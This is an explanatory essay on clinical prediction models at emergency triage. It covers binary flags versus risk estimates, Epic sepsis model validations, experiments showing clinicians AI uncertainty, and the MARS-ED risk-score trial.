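The formula assumes calibrated estimates. In the invented hospital where every patient's true odds were half what the model gave, an estimate of 10% corresponds to a real risk of about 5.3%. If a committee there chose a 10% threshold to get a ratio of nine, the actual ratio would be 18.

### One true flag in five

Suppose 1,000 patients come through triage and 3% are critically ill. The flag has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%.

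| | Critically ill | Not critically ill | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag | 24 | 97 | 121 |
| No flag | 6 | 873 | 879 |
| Total | 30 | 970 | 1,000 |

Of the 121 flags, 24 are right, which gives a positive predictive value of 20%. The flag may still be useful, since a flagged patient is more than six times as likely to be critically ill as the average patient. Its value depends on the harm ratio. If one missed case is as bad as nine false alarms, the 97 false alarms cancel out the benefit of finding about 11 of the 24 patients, leaving a net benefit equivalent to finding 13. If the ratio is four, they cancel out the entire benefit.

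Most of the flags a nurse sees are false alarms. When one flag in five is right, any five flags in a row have about a one-in-three chance of all being false. People who meet many false alarms may start to respond slowly or not at all, which is known as alarm fatigue. If the nurses in this department ignored half of the flags, and had only the flag itself to go on, they would miss about 12 of the 24 true ones.

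Risk estimates would help staff choose which flagged patients to examine first. Suppose 20 of the 121 flagged patients have estimates averaging 50%, and the other 101 have estimates averaging 14%. About 10 of the first group and 14 of the second are critically ill. If staff have time to examine only 20 flagged patients thoroughly, they would find about 10 critically ill patients by starting with the highest estimates, but only about 4 by choosing at random.

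Clinicians have the most reason to doubt the flags that could help them most. A flag on a patient who is visibly collapsing adds little, because the nurse has already acted. A flag is more useful when the patient looked well to her, but then it contradicts her own judgment. *The Paradox of Dissonant Predictions* (Marwaha, Choi and colleagues, 2026) argues that an algorithm can only outperform physicians by sometimes contradicting them, and that physicians don't know how to use a prediction that conflicts with what they believe. A yes-or-no flag gives them little help, because it looks the same whether the predicted risk is 11% or 85%.

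A missing flag can give false reassurance. In the other row of the table, only 6 of the 879 unflagged patients (0.7%) are critically ill, so the reassurance is justified for a typical patient. But those 6 are a fifth of all the critically ill patients, and some of them will worry the nurse for reasons that the model has no data on. Suppose she puts a patient's risk at 30% because he is grey and sweating, and that these signs are independent of what the model measures. The missing flag should then lower her estimate to about 9%. That is still three times the department's average, so she would be ignoring those signs if she took the missing flag to mean "low risk".

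### The Epic Sepsis Model from 2021 to 2026

The best-documented flag of this kind comes from outside triage and warns of sepsis, a severe reaction to infection in which organs begin to fail. Early treatment improves survival. In 2018 the health-records company Epic Systems released a model that scores patients' risk of sepsis and can raise an alert when the score passes a threshold. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it.

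In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested the model on 38,455 hospitalisations at the University of Michigan's hospitals in 2018 and 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of them (7%). At a threshold score of 6, the model would have raised alerts for 6,971 hospitalisations (18%) and still missed 1,709 of the sepsis cases (67%). Its AUC was 0.63. The model caught only 183 patients with sepsis whom clinicians had not treated with antibiotics in time, so its alerts seldom gave staff useful information that they had not already acted on.

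Epic had reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, the study's co-author Karandeep Singh attributes the gap between Epic's figures and the study's to how sepsis was defined. Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset by when clinicians intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. A model built that way learns to predict when clinicians will recognise sepsis, which they sometimes miss. Singh also says that an alerted patient had a 12% chance of having sepsis, so staff would have to evaluate eight patients to find one case, even if they responded only to each patient's first alert. Jercich reports in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* that Epic disputed the study.

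The first version performed only slightly better in later data. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (2026) combined three studies of it, covering over 900,000 patients or hospital stays, and found a pooled AUC of 0.65. The studies used three different thresholds, 5, 6 and 8, so an "Epic alert" did not mean the same thing in all of them.

Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in November 2022. It is a different type of model that hospitals can retrain on their own patients, and it uses a clinical definition of sepsis called Sepsis-3 instead of billing codes. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested it on 227,091 emergency and inpatient encounters at four US health systems, all of which had retrained it locally. The first version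 kept running unseen in the background, so both versions scored the same patients.

| At a sensitivity of 60% | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| AUC, range over the four systems | 0.65 to 0.84 | 0.82 to 0.92 |
| Positive predictive value, range | 7% to 14% | 13% to 26% |

The second version was better at every site, but between 74% and 87% of the patients it flagged did not have sepsis. Even these figures may overstate its accuracy, because Sepsis-3, as the team applied it, counts only patients for whom clinicians ordered cultures and antibiotics, and a live alert can prompt those orders. Wong and colleagues found that the recorded rate of sepsis did not change when the second version went live, which suggests the effect was small. According to Epic, 731 hospitals were using the second version in August 2025, while more than 100 health care organisations still used the first.

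In this study, Michigan needed a threshold score of 14 to reach a sensitivity of 60%, while Emory Healthcare in Atlanta needed 37. A score of 25 would be well above the threshold at Michigan and well below it at Emory, but a clinician who sees only the flag can't tell. These thresholds also can't be used in the harm-ratio formula, because the score runs from 0 to 100 but isn't a probability.

The alert also doesn't tell the clinician how soon sepsis is likely. When each score above the threshold was evaluated separately, staff at the four systems would have had to check 24 to 69 such scores to find one patient who developed sepsis within the next four hours. For sepsis at any time in the hospital stay, the range was 4 to 8. A chance of one in four to one in eight might justify putting a patient on a watch list, but it is harder to justify calling a physician to the bedside at once when the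 chance of sepsis in the next four hours is a few per cent at most.

A missing alert is ambiguous as well. Epic advises hospitals to disregard scores from the first hour if the patient has no blood count yet, because those scores are too erratic. Between 10% and 30% of the patients with sepsis at each system met the definition of sepsis within that hour, before having a blood count, so the study had to exclude them. Triage happens within that first hour, so a clinician who sees no alert then can't tell whether the model calculated a low risk or had no usable score.

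*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, a preprint by Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), reports results from real patients that are close to those for the invented 1,000. They tested the second version of the model, without local retraining, on 31,951 hospitalisations in the Boston area, 3.3% of which involved sepsis. At a threshold score of 25, which Epic recommends as a starting point, the model had a sensitivity of 62% and a specificity of 87.6%, with six false alerts for each true one. But the model recalculates the score every 15 minutes, so a clinician may see many alerts during one stay. When Tuttle and colleagues checked whether sepsis followed each prediction during the stay within eight hours, there were 24 false alerts for each true one.

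Hospitals often mute alerts for some hours after the first one to spare staff the repetition. In the Boston data, muting for eight hours lowered the AUC from 0.62 to 0.53, barely better than chance. Tuttle and colleagues think early false alerts silenced later ones that would have come closer to the onset of sepsis. They expect 24 false alerts for each true one to be unsustainable in practice, but they didn't measure alarm fatigue, and no clinician saw the model's output.

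*External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (2024) cites sensitivities from 10% to 100% and positive predictive values from 5.8% to 54% for sepsis alerts built into electronic records in emergency departments. A clinician can see the same word on the screen at either end of these ranges.

### Triage models without their thresholds

Published studies of triage models often leave out information a hospital would need to judge a flag. *Technological Integration in Triage With AI and Machine Learning* (Ashour, Sami and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 27 studies of digital triage, including telephone and video services. Four studies of adults in emergency departments, published between 2018 and 2021, were similar enough to combine. Their models predicted critical care or deterioration with a pooled AUC of 0.874 (95% confidence interval 0.845 to 0.898). The expected range in a new department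 was wider, from 0.803 to 0.922. In each study, the model's AUC was 0.065 to 0.120 higher than that of conventional triage.

Ashour and colleagues pooled AUCs because most studies didn't report sensitivity and specificity together at a stated threshold. An AUC alone doesn't determine either figure. If the model's scores for ill and other patients follow two bell curves of equal width, an AUC of 0.874 fits every row of this table for 10,000 visits, 300 of them by critically ill patients.

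| Specificity | Sensitivity | Missed cases | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 49% | 153 | 485 |
| 90% | 63% | 110 | 970 |
| 80% | 78% | 65 | 1,940 |

These systems are very different to work with, and a hospital can't tell from the AUC which one it is buying. The example with 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity was generous, because on the same assumption it needs an AUC of about 0.93, slightly above the top of the expected range.

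Calibration data were also patchy, and the reviewers could not pool them. Without calibration, a hospital can't tell what harm ratio its threshold implies. Of the 14 prediction-model studies that the reviewers rated, one had a low risk of bias. Six had a high risk and seven an unclear risk, mostly because of how the researchers had analysed and validated their models.

The review also projects that AI-assisted triage might lead to 12 to 38 fewer missed cases of critical illness and 45 to 120 more false escalations per 10,000 emergency visits. Ashour and colleagues describe these projections as illustrative. They calculated them from the few studies that reported results at a threshold, some of which were about infection or hospital admission. Where a study gave no prevalence, they typically assumed that 5% to 10% of patients were critically ill.

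That assumption makes a large difference to the trade-off. Suppose a model raises sensitivity by three percentage points and lowers specificity by one.

| Share of patients critically ill | Missed cases avoided per 10,000 | Extra false escalations per 10,000 | False escalations per case avoided |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 30 | 90 | 3 |
| 5% | 15 | 95 | 6 |
| 3% | 9 | 97 | 11 |

About 3% of visits in the Californian records involved critical treatment. If that rate is typical, a hospital that considers a missed case nine times as bad as a false alarm should reject this change, although it would accept the change at the prevalence the reviewers assumed.

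### Physicians who kept believing a wrong label

In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) tested whether physicians recruited online would notice from experience that a model's flags were wrong. Each physician saw 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease, one after another. The instructions said that an AI system had labelled the patients, 30 as highly sensitive to a new treatment and 30 as "lowly sensitive". The physician chose whether to treat each patient and then immediately learned whether the patient had recovered. The labels were meaningless, because both groups had the same chance of recovery.

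The treatment worked in the first experiment, which had 105 physicians, and did nothing in the second, which had 118 others. At the end of each experiment, the physicians rated the treatment's effectiveness for each group from 0 to 100.

| | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Patients who recover with treatment | 70% | 70% |
| Patients who recover without treatment | 20% | 70% |
| "Highly sensitive" patients treated | 89% | 78% |
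| "Lowly sensitive" patients treated | 56% | 37% |
| Rated effectiveness, "highly sensitive" | 69.5 | 67.6 |
| Rated effectiveness, "lowly sensitive" | 51.0 | 47.2 |
| Correct rating for both groups | 50 | 0 |

In both experiments, physicians rated the treatment about 20 points more effective for patients with the favourable label, although the true difference was zero. In the first experiment, their rating for the other group was almost exactly right, so the label seems to have raised their rating for the favourably labelled group without lowering it for the other. In the second, the treatment had no effect, but they rated it moderately effective for both groups. Physicians in the first experiment who thought the AI was more reliable did not treat either group detectably more or less often.

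The physicians' treatment choices helped to hide the error. In the first experiment, they treated an average of about 27 of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients and 17 of the 30 others. At the programmed rates, about 19 patients in the first group and 14 in the second would recover. A physician who only counted recoveries would have thought the label was correct, although the difference came entirely from treating one group more often. To discover the error, physicians had to compare the two groups separately for treated and untreated patients, but they had little to compare with only about three untreated patients in the "highly sensitive" group.

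Emergency department staff who order more tests for flagged patients will find more illness among them, partly because they looked harder. They may never learn about an unflagged patient who deteriorated after going home.

The experiment has clear limits as evidence about triage. The physicians had no history or examination findings, knew nothing about the disease, and did not know whether anyone had validated the AI. Vinas and colleagues acknowledge that deferring to the system may have been reasonable given how little the physicians knew, though they think the recoveries should at least have led them to correct their ratings. The experiment shows that physicians can go on believing a wrong binary classification as evidence against it accumulates. It does not show that a graded output would have protected them, because no group of physicians saw a percentage or an interval instead of a label.

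### When a flag is the right output

A nurse often has to turn a risk estimate into a yes-or-no choice, such as whether to call a physician now. If the screen shows 12%, each nurse applies their own threshold, and one may call a physician for a patient whom another would leave waiting. A flag applies the same threshold to everyone. A hospital can set that threshold in advance, using its own data and taking time to debate the harm ratio, which is better than leaving a tired nurse to improvise one during a shift. A flag is also quick to read, and a nurse with a queue of patients may not have time to interpret a range.

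These advantages are greatest when the flag triggers a defined action that uses few resources. Suppose every flag in the department with 1,000 patients means "repeat the vital signs", which takes five minutes. The 121 flags then use about ten hours of nursing time, or 25 minutes for each critically ill patient flagged. Few departments would object to that, even though four in five flags are false. If each flag instead means an hour in a resuscitation bed, 97 of the 121 bed-hours go to patients who don't need them.

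Some departments already use simple rules like this without a model, such as the electrocardiogram protocol in the Californian hospitals. Wong and colleagues recommend that hospitals using the second Epic model add a step, such as a team huddle or a bedside check by a nurse, to separate true alerts from false ones.

Different actions need different thresholds. A hospital might want repeated vital signs at 5% risk and an immediate call to a physician at 20%, and a single flag can't trigger both. Several flags or a recommended triage level can, though only trials in working departments can show whether staff do better with those than with a score. The hospital can also print the flag's local record beside it, such as "about 1 in 5 patients flagged here needed critical care". The nurse can read this in a second and learn how far to trust an average flag. If the hospital has attached no action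 to the flag, she has to choose one herself, and how drastic it should be depends on a risk estimate she can't see.

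## Experiments that showed clinicians the model's uncertainty

Some clinicians tell researchers they want predictive software to show how uncertain its predictions are. In experiments that gave clinicians this information, or something close to it, the benefit was smaller than those requests would suggest. The participants were clinicians looking for melanoma, radiologists reading chest X-rays, oncologists estimating survival, and telehealth staff deciding who had strep throat. None of the experiments took place at a triage desk.

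### What clinicians ask to see

Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, interviewed seven doctors and seven nurses who work in Australian intensive care. The clinicians saw a prototype that predicts, up to eight hours ahead, when a deteriorating patient will set off the hospital's early-warning system. Six of the 14 wanted to know how certain the model was and what biases it might have. One doctor asked for "shades of confidence", perhaps with confidence intervals. But seven wanted explanations to be simple, concise and optional, five wanted clear graphics with minimal text, and three wanted colour coding such as traffic lights.

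These wishes are hard to reconcile, because a range adds two more numbers to a screen that staff want to read at a glance. The participants also had little experience on which to base these wishes. Eleven had used decision-support tools, but none driven by AI, and the other three had used no computer-based decision-support tools. Rahman and colleagues counted a wish if a participant raised it at least once, so the eight who did not mention certainty may not have cared about it or may not have thought of it.

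Clinicians react more specifically when they can see a display. Harrigan, Morgenshtern and colleagues (2021), in *Considerations for Visualizing Uncertainty in Clinical Machine Learning Models*, sketched three charts for a model that continuously estimates a patient's risk of cardiac arrest in the next ten minutes. One chart showed the risk with its error, another used spatial changes to highlight periods of low uncertainty, and the third used changes in colour to highlight periods of high uncertainty. The team discussed the sketches with five cardiac critical care clinicians at a children's hospital.

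All five clinicians at first preferred the simple chart. But when they used it to discuss what they would do for the patient, they mostly talked about the risk score alone. With the spatial chart, all five discussed how the score and its uncertainty were related. In the colour sketch, colour showed how unsure the model was, and all five mistrusted it because it reminded them of a faulty monitor. Traffic lights, which some of the Australian clinicians wanted, usually show how ill the patient is instead.

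Seeing the uncertainty raised the five clinicians' trust in a given score, but it did not make the information more useful for deciding what to do. They said they would reassess any patient whose predicted risk was rising, however uncertain the model was. They were more interested in the cause of the uncertainty, such as a sensor lead that had fallen off or too little time on the monitor. A nurse who knows that a lead has fallen off can reattach it, but she can't tell what to fix from "plus or minus nine points" alone. Because the study involved only five people talking about sketches, it can't show how common these reactions are.

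A later, larger survey found that nurses' opinions of intervals varied with the kind of interval. In *Clinician-in-the-Loop Smart Home System to Detect Urinary Tract Infection Flare-Ups*, Ugwu, Fritz and colleagues (2025) asked 42 nurses about a model that uses data from motion and door sensors in older people's homes to detect signs of infection. The nurses rated three kinds of plot on six questions, including whether they could trust the information and whether it might influence their decisions. They were divided about plots of a single prediction. Most disliked the intervals from a simple method, which averaged 60 percentage points wide in tests, and most liked those from the team's own method, which averaged 20. One nurse said a smaller range would make the tool more attractive for diagnosis.

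A narrow interval leaves less doubt than a wide one, so it is reasonable to prefer it if it is right as often. Ugwu and colleagues present their intervals as a form of conformal prediction, guaranteed to contain the right answer at least 90% of the time, but their formulas as written don't guarantee this. The formulas represent "no infection" as 0.25 and "infection" as 0.75, and centre each interval on the value for the answer the model favours. An interval 20 points wide can't reach the other value, so it contains the right answer only when the model favours that answer, which the underlying model did about 69% of the time. The nurses therefore gave their best ratings to intervals that were probably overconfident, and they could not have known this from the plots. The survey recorded only opinions, so it does not show what the nurses would have done for a patient.

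### Trust and agreement can move separately

Clinicians who use a model's stated confidence should trust its uncertain predictions less. Chanda, Hauser and colleagues (2024) collected data that could test this in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*. They asked 116 clinicians to distinguish melanomas from harmless moles in magnified images. The clinicians worked first alone, then with the AI's diagnosis, and finally with the diagnosis, an explanation of it and the AI's confidence. In the two stages with AI, they rated their trust in the AI and their confidence in their own diagnosis for each image.

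| | Diagnosis only | Diagnosis, explanation and confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Trust when the AI was confident | 6.74 | 6.95 |
| Trust when the AI was uncertain | 6.67 | 6.96 |
| Own confidence when the AI was confident | 7.54 | 7.82 |
| Own confidence when the AI was uncertain | 7.47 | 7.69 |
| Diagnostic accuracy | 72.3% | 73.2% |
| Agreement with the AI | 77.1% | 79.5% |
| Agreement with the AI when it was wrong | 63.0% | 67.9% |

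Clinicians trusted the AI just as much when they could see it was uncertain as when it was confident. Their trust did vary, averaging 7.55 when they agreed with the AI and 4.80 when they disagreed, so they seem to have judged it largely by whether its answer matched their own. That is a poor test, because a clinician and a model can both be wrong about the same image.

Seeing the AI's confidence may have slightly affected how sure the clinicians were of their own diagnoses. In the final phase, they were 0.13 points surer when the AI was confident than when it was uncertain, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. But the gap had already been 0.07 points when they couldn't see the AI's confidence, perhaps because the same images were easy for both the clinicians and the AI. The display can explain only about 0.06 points of the final difference.

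The AI's diagnoses raised the clinicians' accuracy, averaged across melanomas and moles, from 66.2% to 72.3%. When they also saw explanations and the AI's confidence, they scored 73.2%, but this further rise could easily be chance. Both scores with the AI's help were below the 81% that it achieved on its own test images. The added information also did not visibly help clinicians reject the AI's errors. They agreed with wrong diagnoses 4.8 percentage points more often than when they saw only the diagnosis, with a confidence interval from 1.2 points less to 10.9 points more. Because the explanations and the confidence appeared together, the experiment can't show what either would have done alone. A persuasive explanation might have cancelled out a warning that the AI was unsure.

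In *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening*, Gomez, Smith and colleagues (2024) found that trust and agreement moved in opposite directions. They asked 121 US telehealth providers to judge eight patients with sore throats from a photograph and a list of symptoms. For the first four patients, the screen showed the Centor score, an established checklist, and a percentage likelihood of strep throat. For the other four, it showed "POSITIVE" or "NEGATIVE" from a mock AI system. Each provider saw one kind of supporting information with the AI's answer: accuracy figures for the system, the features behind the answer, or similar cases.

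| | Centor score with likelihood | AI answer with accuracy figures | AI answer with features | AI answer with similar cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the tool | 42% | 69% | 63% | 76% |
| Sensitivity | 10% | 62% | 60% | 62% |
| Specificity | 75% | 77% | 65% | 90% |
| Average trust rating | 4.95 | 4.65 | 4.62 | 4.82 |
| Patients without strep sent for a test | 30% | 45% | 51% | 40% |

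The providers agreed with the AI much more often than with the Centor score, but they trusted two of the AI's three versions less than the score. With those two versions, they also sent more patients without strep for a confirmatory test. Gomez and colleagues think providers trusted the Centor score because it is familiar and medical organisations endorse it. They also cite a small study in which certainty was the main source of radiologists' trust in an algorithm for breast lesions. That finding is hard to reconcile with the melanoma results.

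Providers in this experiment identified 10% of strep cases when they saw a likelihood and about 60% when they saw a yes-or-no answer, but the scoring favoured the yes-or-no answer. The likelihoods were 11% to 17% for patients with strep and 5% to 10% for patients without it, and Gomez and colleagues counted "positive" as the right answer for the higher range. A provider who saw 14% and answered "negative" had understood the number, since 86 of 100 such patients would not have strep. The comparison was also flawed because the providers always used the Centor score first, the two tools covered different patients, and the AI was never wrong, so agreeing with it could only help.

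The same misunderstanding could arise at triage. A nurse who sees "12% risk of intensive care" may correctly conclude that the patient will probably not need it and leave him in the waiting room, even though 12% is above the hospital's decision threshold of 10%. A screen that shows a percentage should therefore show the threshold as well.

### Probabilities and diagnostic accuracy

*Human–computer collaboration for skin cancer recognition* (Tschandl, Rinner and colleagues, 2020) compared three displays of a skin-image model's output: a probability for every possible diagnosis, a single probability that the lesion was malignant, and similar images with known diagnoses. The trade outlet HealthExec reports that 302 raters from 41 countries took part, just over half of them board-certified dermatologists, and that the full list of probabilities raised their accuracy from 63.6% to 77.0%. According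 to Gomez and colleagues, only the full list, of the three displays, improved on working without support.

The list probably did better because it matched the task. If a model gives a lesion a 50% probability of being a mole, 35% melanoma, 10% basal cell carcinoma and 5% a harmless keratosis, the single figure would be a 45% risk of malignancy. That would help a rater decide whether to remove the lesion, but not whether to call it melanoma or basal cell carcinoma. A triage nurse has to choose one of five acuity levels, so the equivalent display would be a probability for each level, or a prediction set such as {2, 3}. With only a single risk of intensive care, the nurse would still have to work out the level.

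Some systems display a short list of answers without probabilities. *Human-AI interaction in skin cancer diagnosis*, a 2024 review, includes a study whose model gave its top three diagnoses. Such a list can't show uncertainty, because it always has three entries, however uncertain the model is. Prediction sets tend to be shorter when the model is less uncertain.

Showing clinicians the full list of probabilities also had risks. The least experienced raters changed their diagnoses more often than their colleagues, which helps when the model is right. But in the same research, faulty AI could mislead clinicians at every level of experience.

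Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, studied how clinicians combine an AI's probability with their own judgement. They recruited 227 professional radiologists to read chest X-rays of past patients. The radiologists saw the X-ray alone, with the AI's probability for each disease, with the patient's clinical history, or with both. The researchers compared the radiologists' answers with the pooled opinion of five experienced chest radiologists.

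The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, but seeing its probabilities did not make them more accurate on average, whereas seeing the clinical history did. The radiologists' own probabilities moved towards the AI's predictions, so they had not ignored it. They became more accurate when its predictions were very confident and less accurate when its predictions were uncertain. The AI also helped radiologists who were unsure about a case and harmed those who were confident.

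An extra prediction can't, on average, harm someone who weighs it correctly, because that person can always give it no weight. Agarwal and colleagues attribute the losses to two errors. The radiologists gave the AI's evidence too little weight, and they also treated it as independent of their own, although both came largely from the same X-ray. A simplified version of their model shows how these errors combine. Let R be the factor by which the radiologist's own reading raises the odds of disease, A the factor for the AI's prediction, and w the weight the radiologist gives the AI. The radiologist's final estimate is then

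final odds = initial odds × R × A^w.

With w = 1, this is correct for two independent pieces of evidence. Suppose a disease affects 10% of patients (odds of 1 to 9). The radiologist sees a faint shadow and puts the risk at 40% (odds of 2 to 3), so R = 6. The AI has detected the same shadow and also gives 40%, so A = 6.

| How the radiologist treats the AI's 40% | Final estimate |
|---|---|
| As the same evidence, counted once | 40% |
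| As independent evidence with full weight (w = 1) | 80% |
| As independent evidence with half weight (w = ½) | 62% |

If the AI has used only the shadow, the right answer is 40%. A radiologist who gives the AI only half weight still ends up at 62%, because part of the evidence is counted twice. Agarwal and colleagues show that ignoring this overlap can make the AI's help harmful, while giving the AI too little weight would not do so by itself.

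This overlap is also likely at triage, because the nurse and the model use the same vital signs. If the model rates a patient as high risk because his pulse is fast and his blood pressure is low, and the nurse is already worried for those reasons, its output should add little to her concern. A risk interval doesn't show how much of the evidence behind the estimate she has already considered. A narrow interval might even make the double counting worse by making the model look more authoritative.

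Agarwal and colleagues then calculated who should read each case, given the accuracy of each arrangement and the cost of radiologists' time. For most patients, the best choice was either a radiologist alone or the AI alone. A radiologist with the AI's prediction was rarely best, though this would change for many patients if radiologists learned to combine the evidence correctly. A hospital can't apply the result directly to triage, because it depends on how the errors of this AI, a 2019 image classifier, compare with those of the radiologists.

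### Better estimates and unchanged decisions

A clinician who estimates risk more accurately may still make the same decisions. Parikh, Ferrell and colleagues (2025) measured estimates and decisions separately in *The Impact of Machine Learning Mortality Risk Prediction on Clinician Prognostic Accuracy*. They gave 51 US oncologists three written cases of advanced lung cancer. For each patient, the oncologists estimated survival in months and decided whether to refer the patient to palliative care, which relieves symptoms, and whether to discuss the patient's wishes for future care. They then read a one-sentence prediction from a hypothetical algorithm and answered again.

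The sentence gave a range such as "18 to 24 months", compared the patient in words with the oncologist's other patients (for example, as having "a poor prognosis"), or did both. Each oncologist saw all three forms, one for each patient, in random order.

| What the oncologist saw | Accurate survival estimates |
|---|---|
| No prediction | 54.9% |
| Comparison in words | 56.8% |
| Range in months | 82.3% |
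| Both | 88.2% |

The words alone made no detectable difference to the accuracy of the oncologists' estimates, probably because "poor" gives no number of months. The range improved accuracy a lot, but the scoring favoured it. An estimate counted as accurate if it was within 33% of a value from a published index, which the researchers had adjusted with advice from oncologists. If that value was 21 months, any estimate from about 14 to 28 months counted as accurate, including any number an oncologist copied from the range of 18 to 24.

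The result shows that oncologists will use a range, but not that they understood it as uncertainty. The sentence didn't specify whether the patient had a 50% or a 95% chance of dying within those months, or whether the range was for the average of similar patients. No group saw a single number for comparison. The researchers based every prediction on the value that counted as correct, so they could not observe over-reliance. They also did not measure trust.

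The oncologists' decisions hardly changed. Before they saw a prediction, they recommended a discussion of future care in 81.7% of cases and palliative care in 69.9%. Afterwards, they changed 1.3% of their recommendations about the discussion and 0.7% of those about palliative care. More than 90% of oncologists had already recommended each for the patient with a poor prognosis, which left little room for change. For the patient with a good prognosis, only 64.7% had recommended the discussion and 43.1% palliative care, although guidelines support both for all three patients.

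Parikh and colleagues suggest that the oncologists may have stuck to decisions they had made moments earlier, or that the predictions may not have changed their estimates enough to make them act. The second explanation fits the patient with a good prognosis. An oncologist who reserves palliative care for patients close to death has no new reason to refer someone with a forecast of 30 to 40 months. A better estimate of survival doesn't correct that oncologist's mistake about when to refer.

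### Why clinicians ask for uncertainty and make little use of it

The gap between what clinicians say and what they do may partly reflect how the studies were done. The intensive-care staff who asked for confidence intervals did not take part in any of the experiments on behaviour. Those experiments tested a statement of confidence, a probability or a range of months, mostly on physicians in other specialties. Nobody has shown that the staff who asked for intervals would ignore them, but there are four plausible reasons they might get less from intervals than they expect.

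A risk interval is hard to interpret without some knowledge of statistics, because the clinician has to know that "5% to 26%" describes the model's uncertainty about a probability, not how ill the patient might become. The experiments provide only indirect evidence of how many clinicians know this. Some of the confusion comes from poor design. One nurse in the urinary-infection survey wanted the marker to sit at the far left or right of the plot when the model was 100% certain. The request was sensible, but the team's formulas centred every interval on 0.25 or 0.75, however certain the model was. Harrigan and colleagues cite research in which people tended to discount uncertainty when a chart emphasised the average. A screen that prints "12%" in large type and the range in small type beneath it may have the same effect.

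Even clinicians who understand an interval may lack the time to think about it. One of the Australian doctors told Rahman and colleagues that clinicians use the tools that take the least effort. If participants in an online experiment make little use of a model's confidence when they have no patients waiting, a triage nurse on a busy shift is unlikely to use it more.

Clinicians may also take uncertainty as a sign that the model is bad. The colour-coded sketch had this effect, and the nurses' dislike of wide intervals may be another example. But a wide interval may correctly show how uncertain a prediction is. A rival system's prediction for the same patient may be just as uncertain, yet look better because the system shows only "12%". If hospitals choose software by asking staff which display they prefer, developers have an incentive to show narrow intervals or none at all.

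Finally, most of these displays gave clinicians nothing to do about the uncertainty. The critical care clinicians would have reassessed a patient with rising risk anyway, and the oncologists could not order a test that would narrow the survival range. A triage nurse can usually learn more about the patient, so a hospital could require nurses to repeat the vital signs within 15 minutes if the interval includes the decision threshold. Nurses would then not need statistical training or time to interpret the range, and the system could show the instruction instead of the interval. None of these experiments tested such a rule, but it would address more of the four problems than a clearer chart would.

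### An interval against a flag at triage

None of the experiments described here gave some triage nurses a flag and others an interval for the same patients. In *Trust Calibration and Patient Decision in AI-Supported Infectious Disease Triage*, Yang and Malliaris (2026) plan to have participants accept or reject an AI system's triage recommendations in realistic scenarios, which will measure reliance directly, as the surveys did not. The design is at an early stage and has no results yet. They plan to vary how often the system is correct and how clear the feedback is, but not the form of the output.

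A direct comparison would use one model and one set of patients, and randomly assign nurses to see "High risk", "12%" or "12% (range 5% to 26%)", each with the threshold stated. The cases would need to include wrong estimates with both wide and narrow intervals, because a wide interval could help nurses catch an error, while a narrow one could make them more likely to accept it.

Such an experiment could be fairly small. In the melanoma study, clinicians who saw only the AI's diagnosis agreed with it 63% of the time when it was wrong. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 63% in one group and 50% in another, researchers would need about 225 responses to wrong outputs in each group. If every nurse saw 30 patients and the output was wrong for six of them, each group would need 38 nurses, plus somewhat more because answers from the same nurse tend to be similar. Three groups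 would need at least 114 nurses, about as many people as took part in the melanoma and strep throat experiments.

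## Risk scores and recommended levels in working emergency departments

Triage models used in hospitals and dispatch centres have mainly taken two forms. Some show a number, such as a risk of death, and leave the clinician to decide what to do. Others recommend an immediate action, such as entering level 2 or sending an ambulance to a particular patient. Recommendations have changed decisions more than numbers have, but the systems also differed in when the output appeared and whether staff could act on it, so the format may not explain the difference.

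### A risk of death that changed one plan in 644

Researchers at Maastricht University Medical Center in the Netherlands developed RISKINDEX, a machine-learning score from 0 to 100 for a patient's risk of dying within 31 days. The score uses age, sex and at least four routine blood tests from the first two hours of the visit. In the MARS-ED trial, they randomly assigned 1,303 emergency patients to usual care with or without the score shown to the physician.

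In *Machine learning for risk stratification in the emergency department (MARS-ED)* (van Dam, van Doorn and colleagues, 2024), physicians first assessed the patient completely. A researcher then asked how worried they were, how ill the patient seemed, and whether they would be surprised if the patient died within 31 days. Physicians in the intervention group saw the score only after answering these questions, next to the average risk for emergency patients of the same age and sex. They then said whether the score was higher or lower than they had expected and whether they wanted to change the plan.

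ReachMD's *MARS-ED Trial* (2026) reports that 90 patients died within 31 days, 45 in each group. The score predicted these deaths with an AUC of 0.84, compared with 0.76 for physicians' ratings of how ill the patient was, 0.74 for their ratings of how worried they were, and 0.73 for the yes-or-no surprise question. The comparison slightly favours the score because a yes-or-no answer sorts patients into only two groups and a rating from 1 to 10 into ten, so many pairs of patients tie, and the AUC calculation counts each tie as half a success.

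Physicians changed the plan for one of the 644 patients in the intervention group. They were asked about a broad range of changes, including ordering another test, consulting a colleague, reassessing the patient, and changing a decision about admission, intensive care or limits on treatment. The score was higher than they expected for 26.6% of patients and lower for 24.6%, so it differed from their expectations for about 330 patients. When planning the trial, van Dam and colleagues wanted it to detect changes in 2% of plans, or about 13 patients in a group of this size. One change in 644 is hard to reconcile with a true rate above about 0.9%.

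Admissions, intensive-care admissions and length of stay were similar in the two groups. The trial was too small to rule out modest effects on most of these, but so few plans changed that the score had no obvious way to affect these outcomes.

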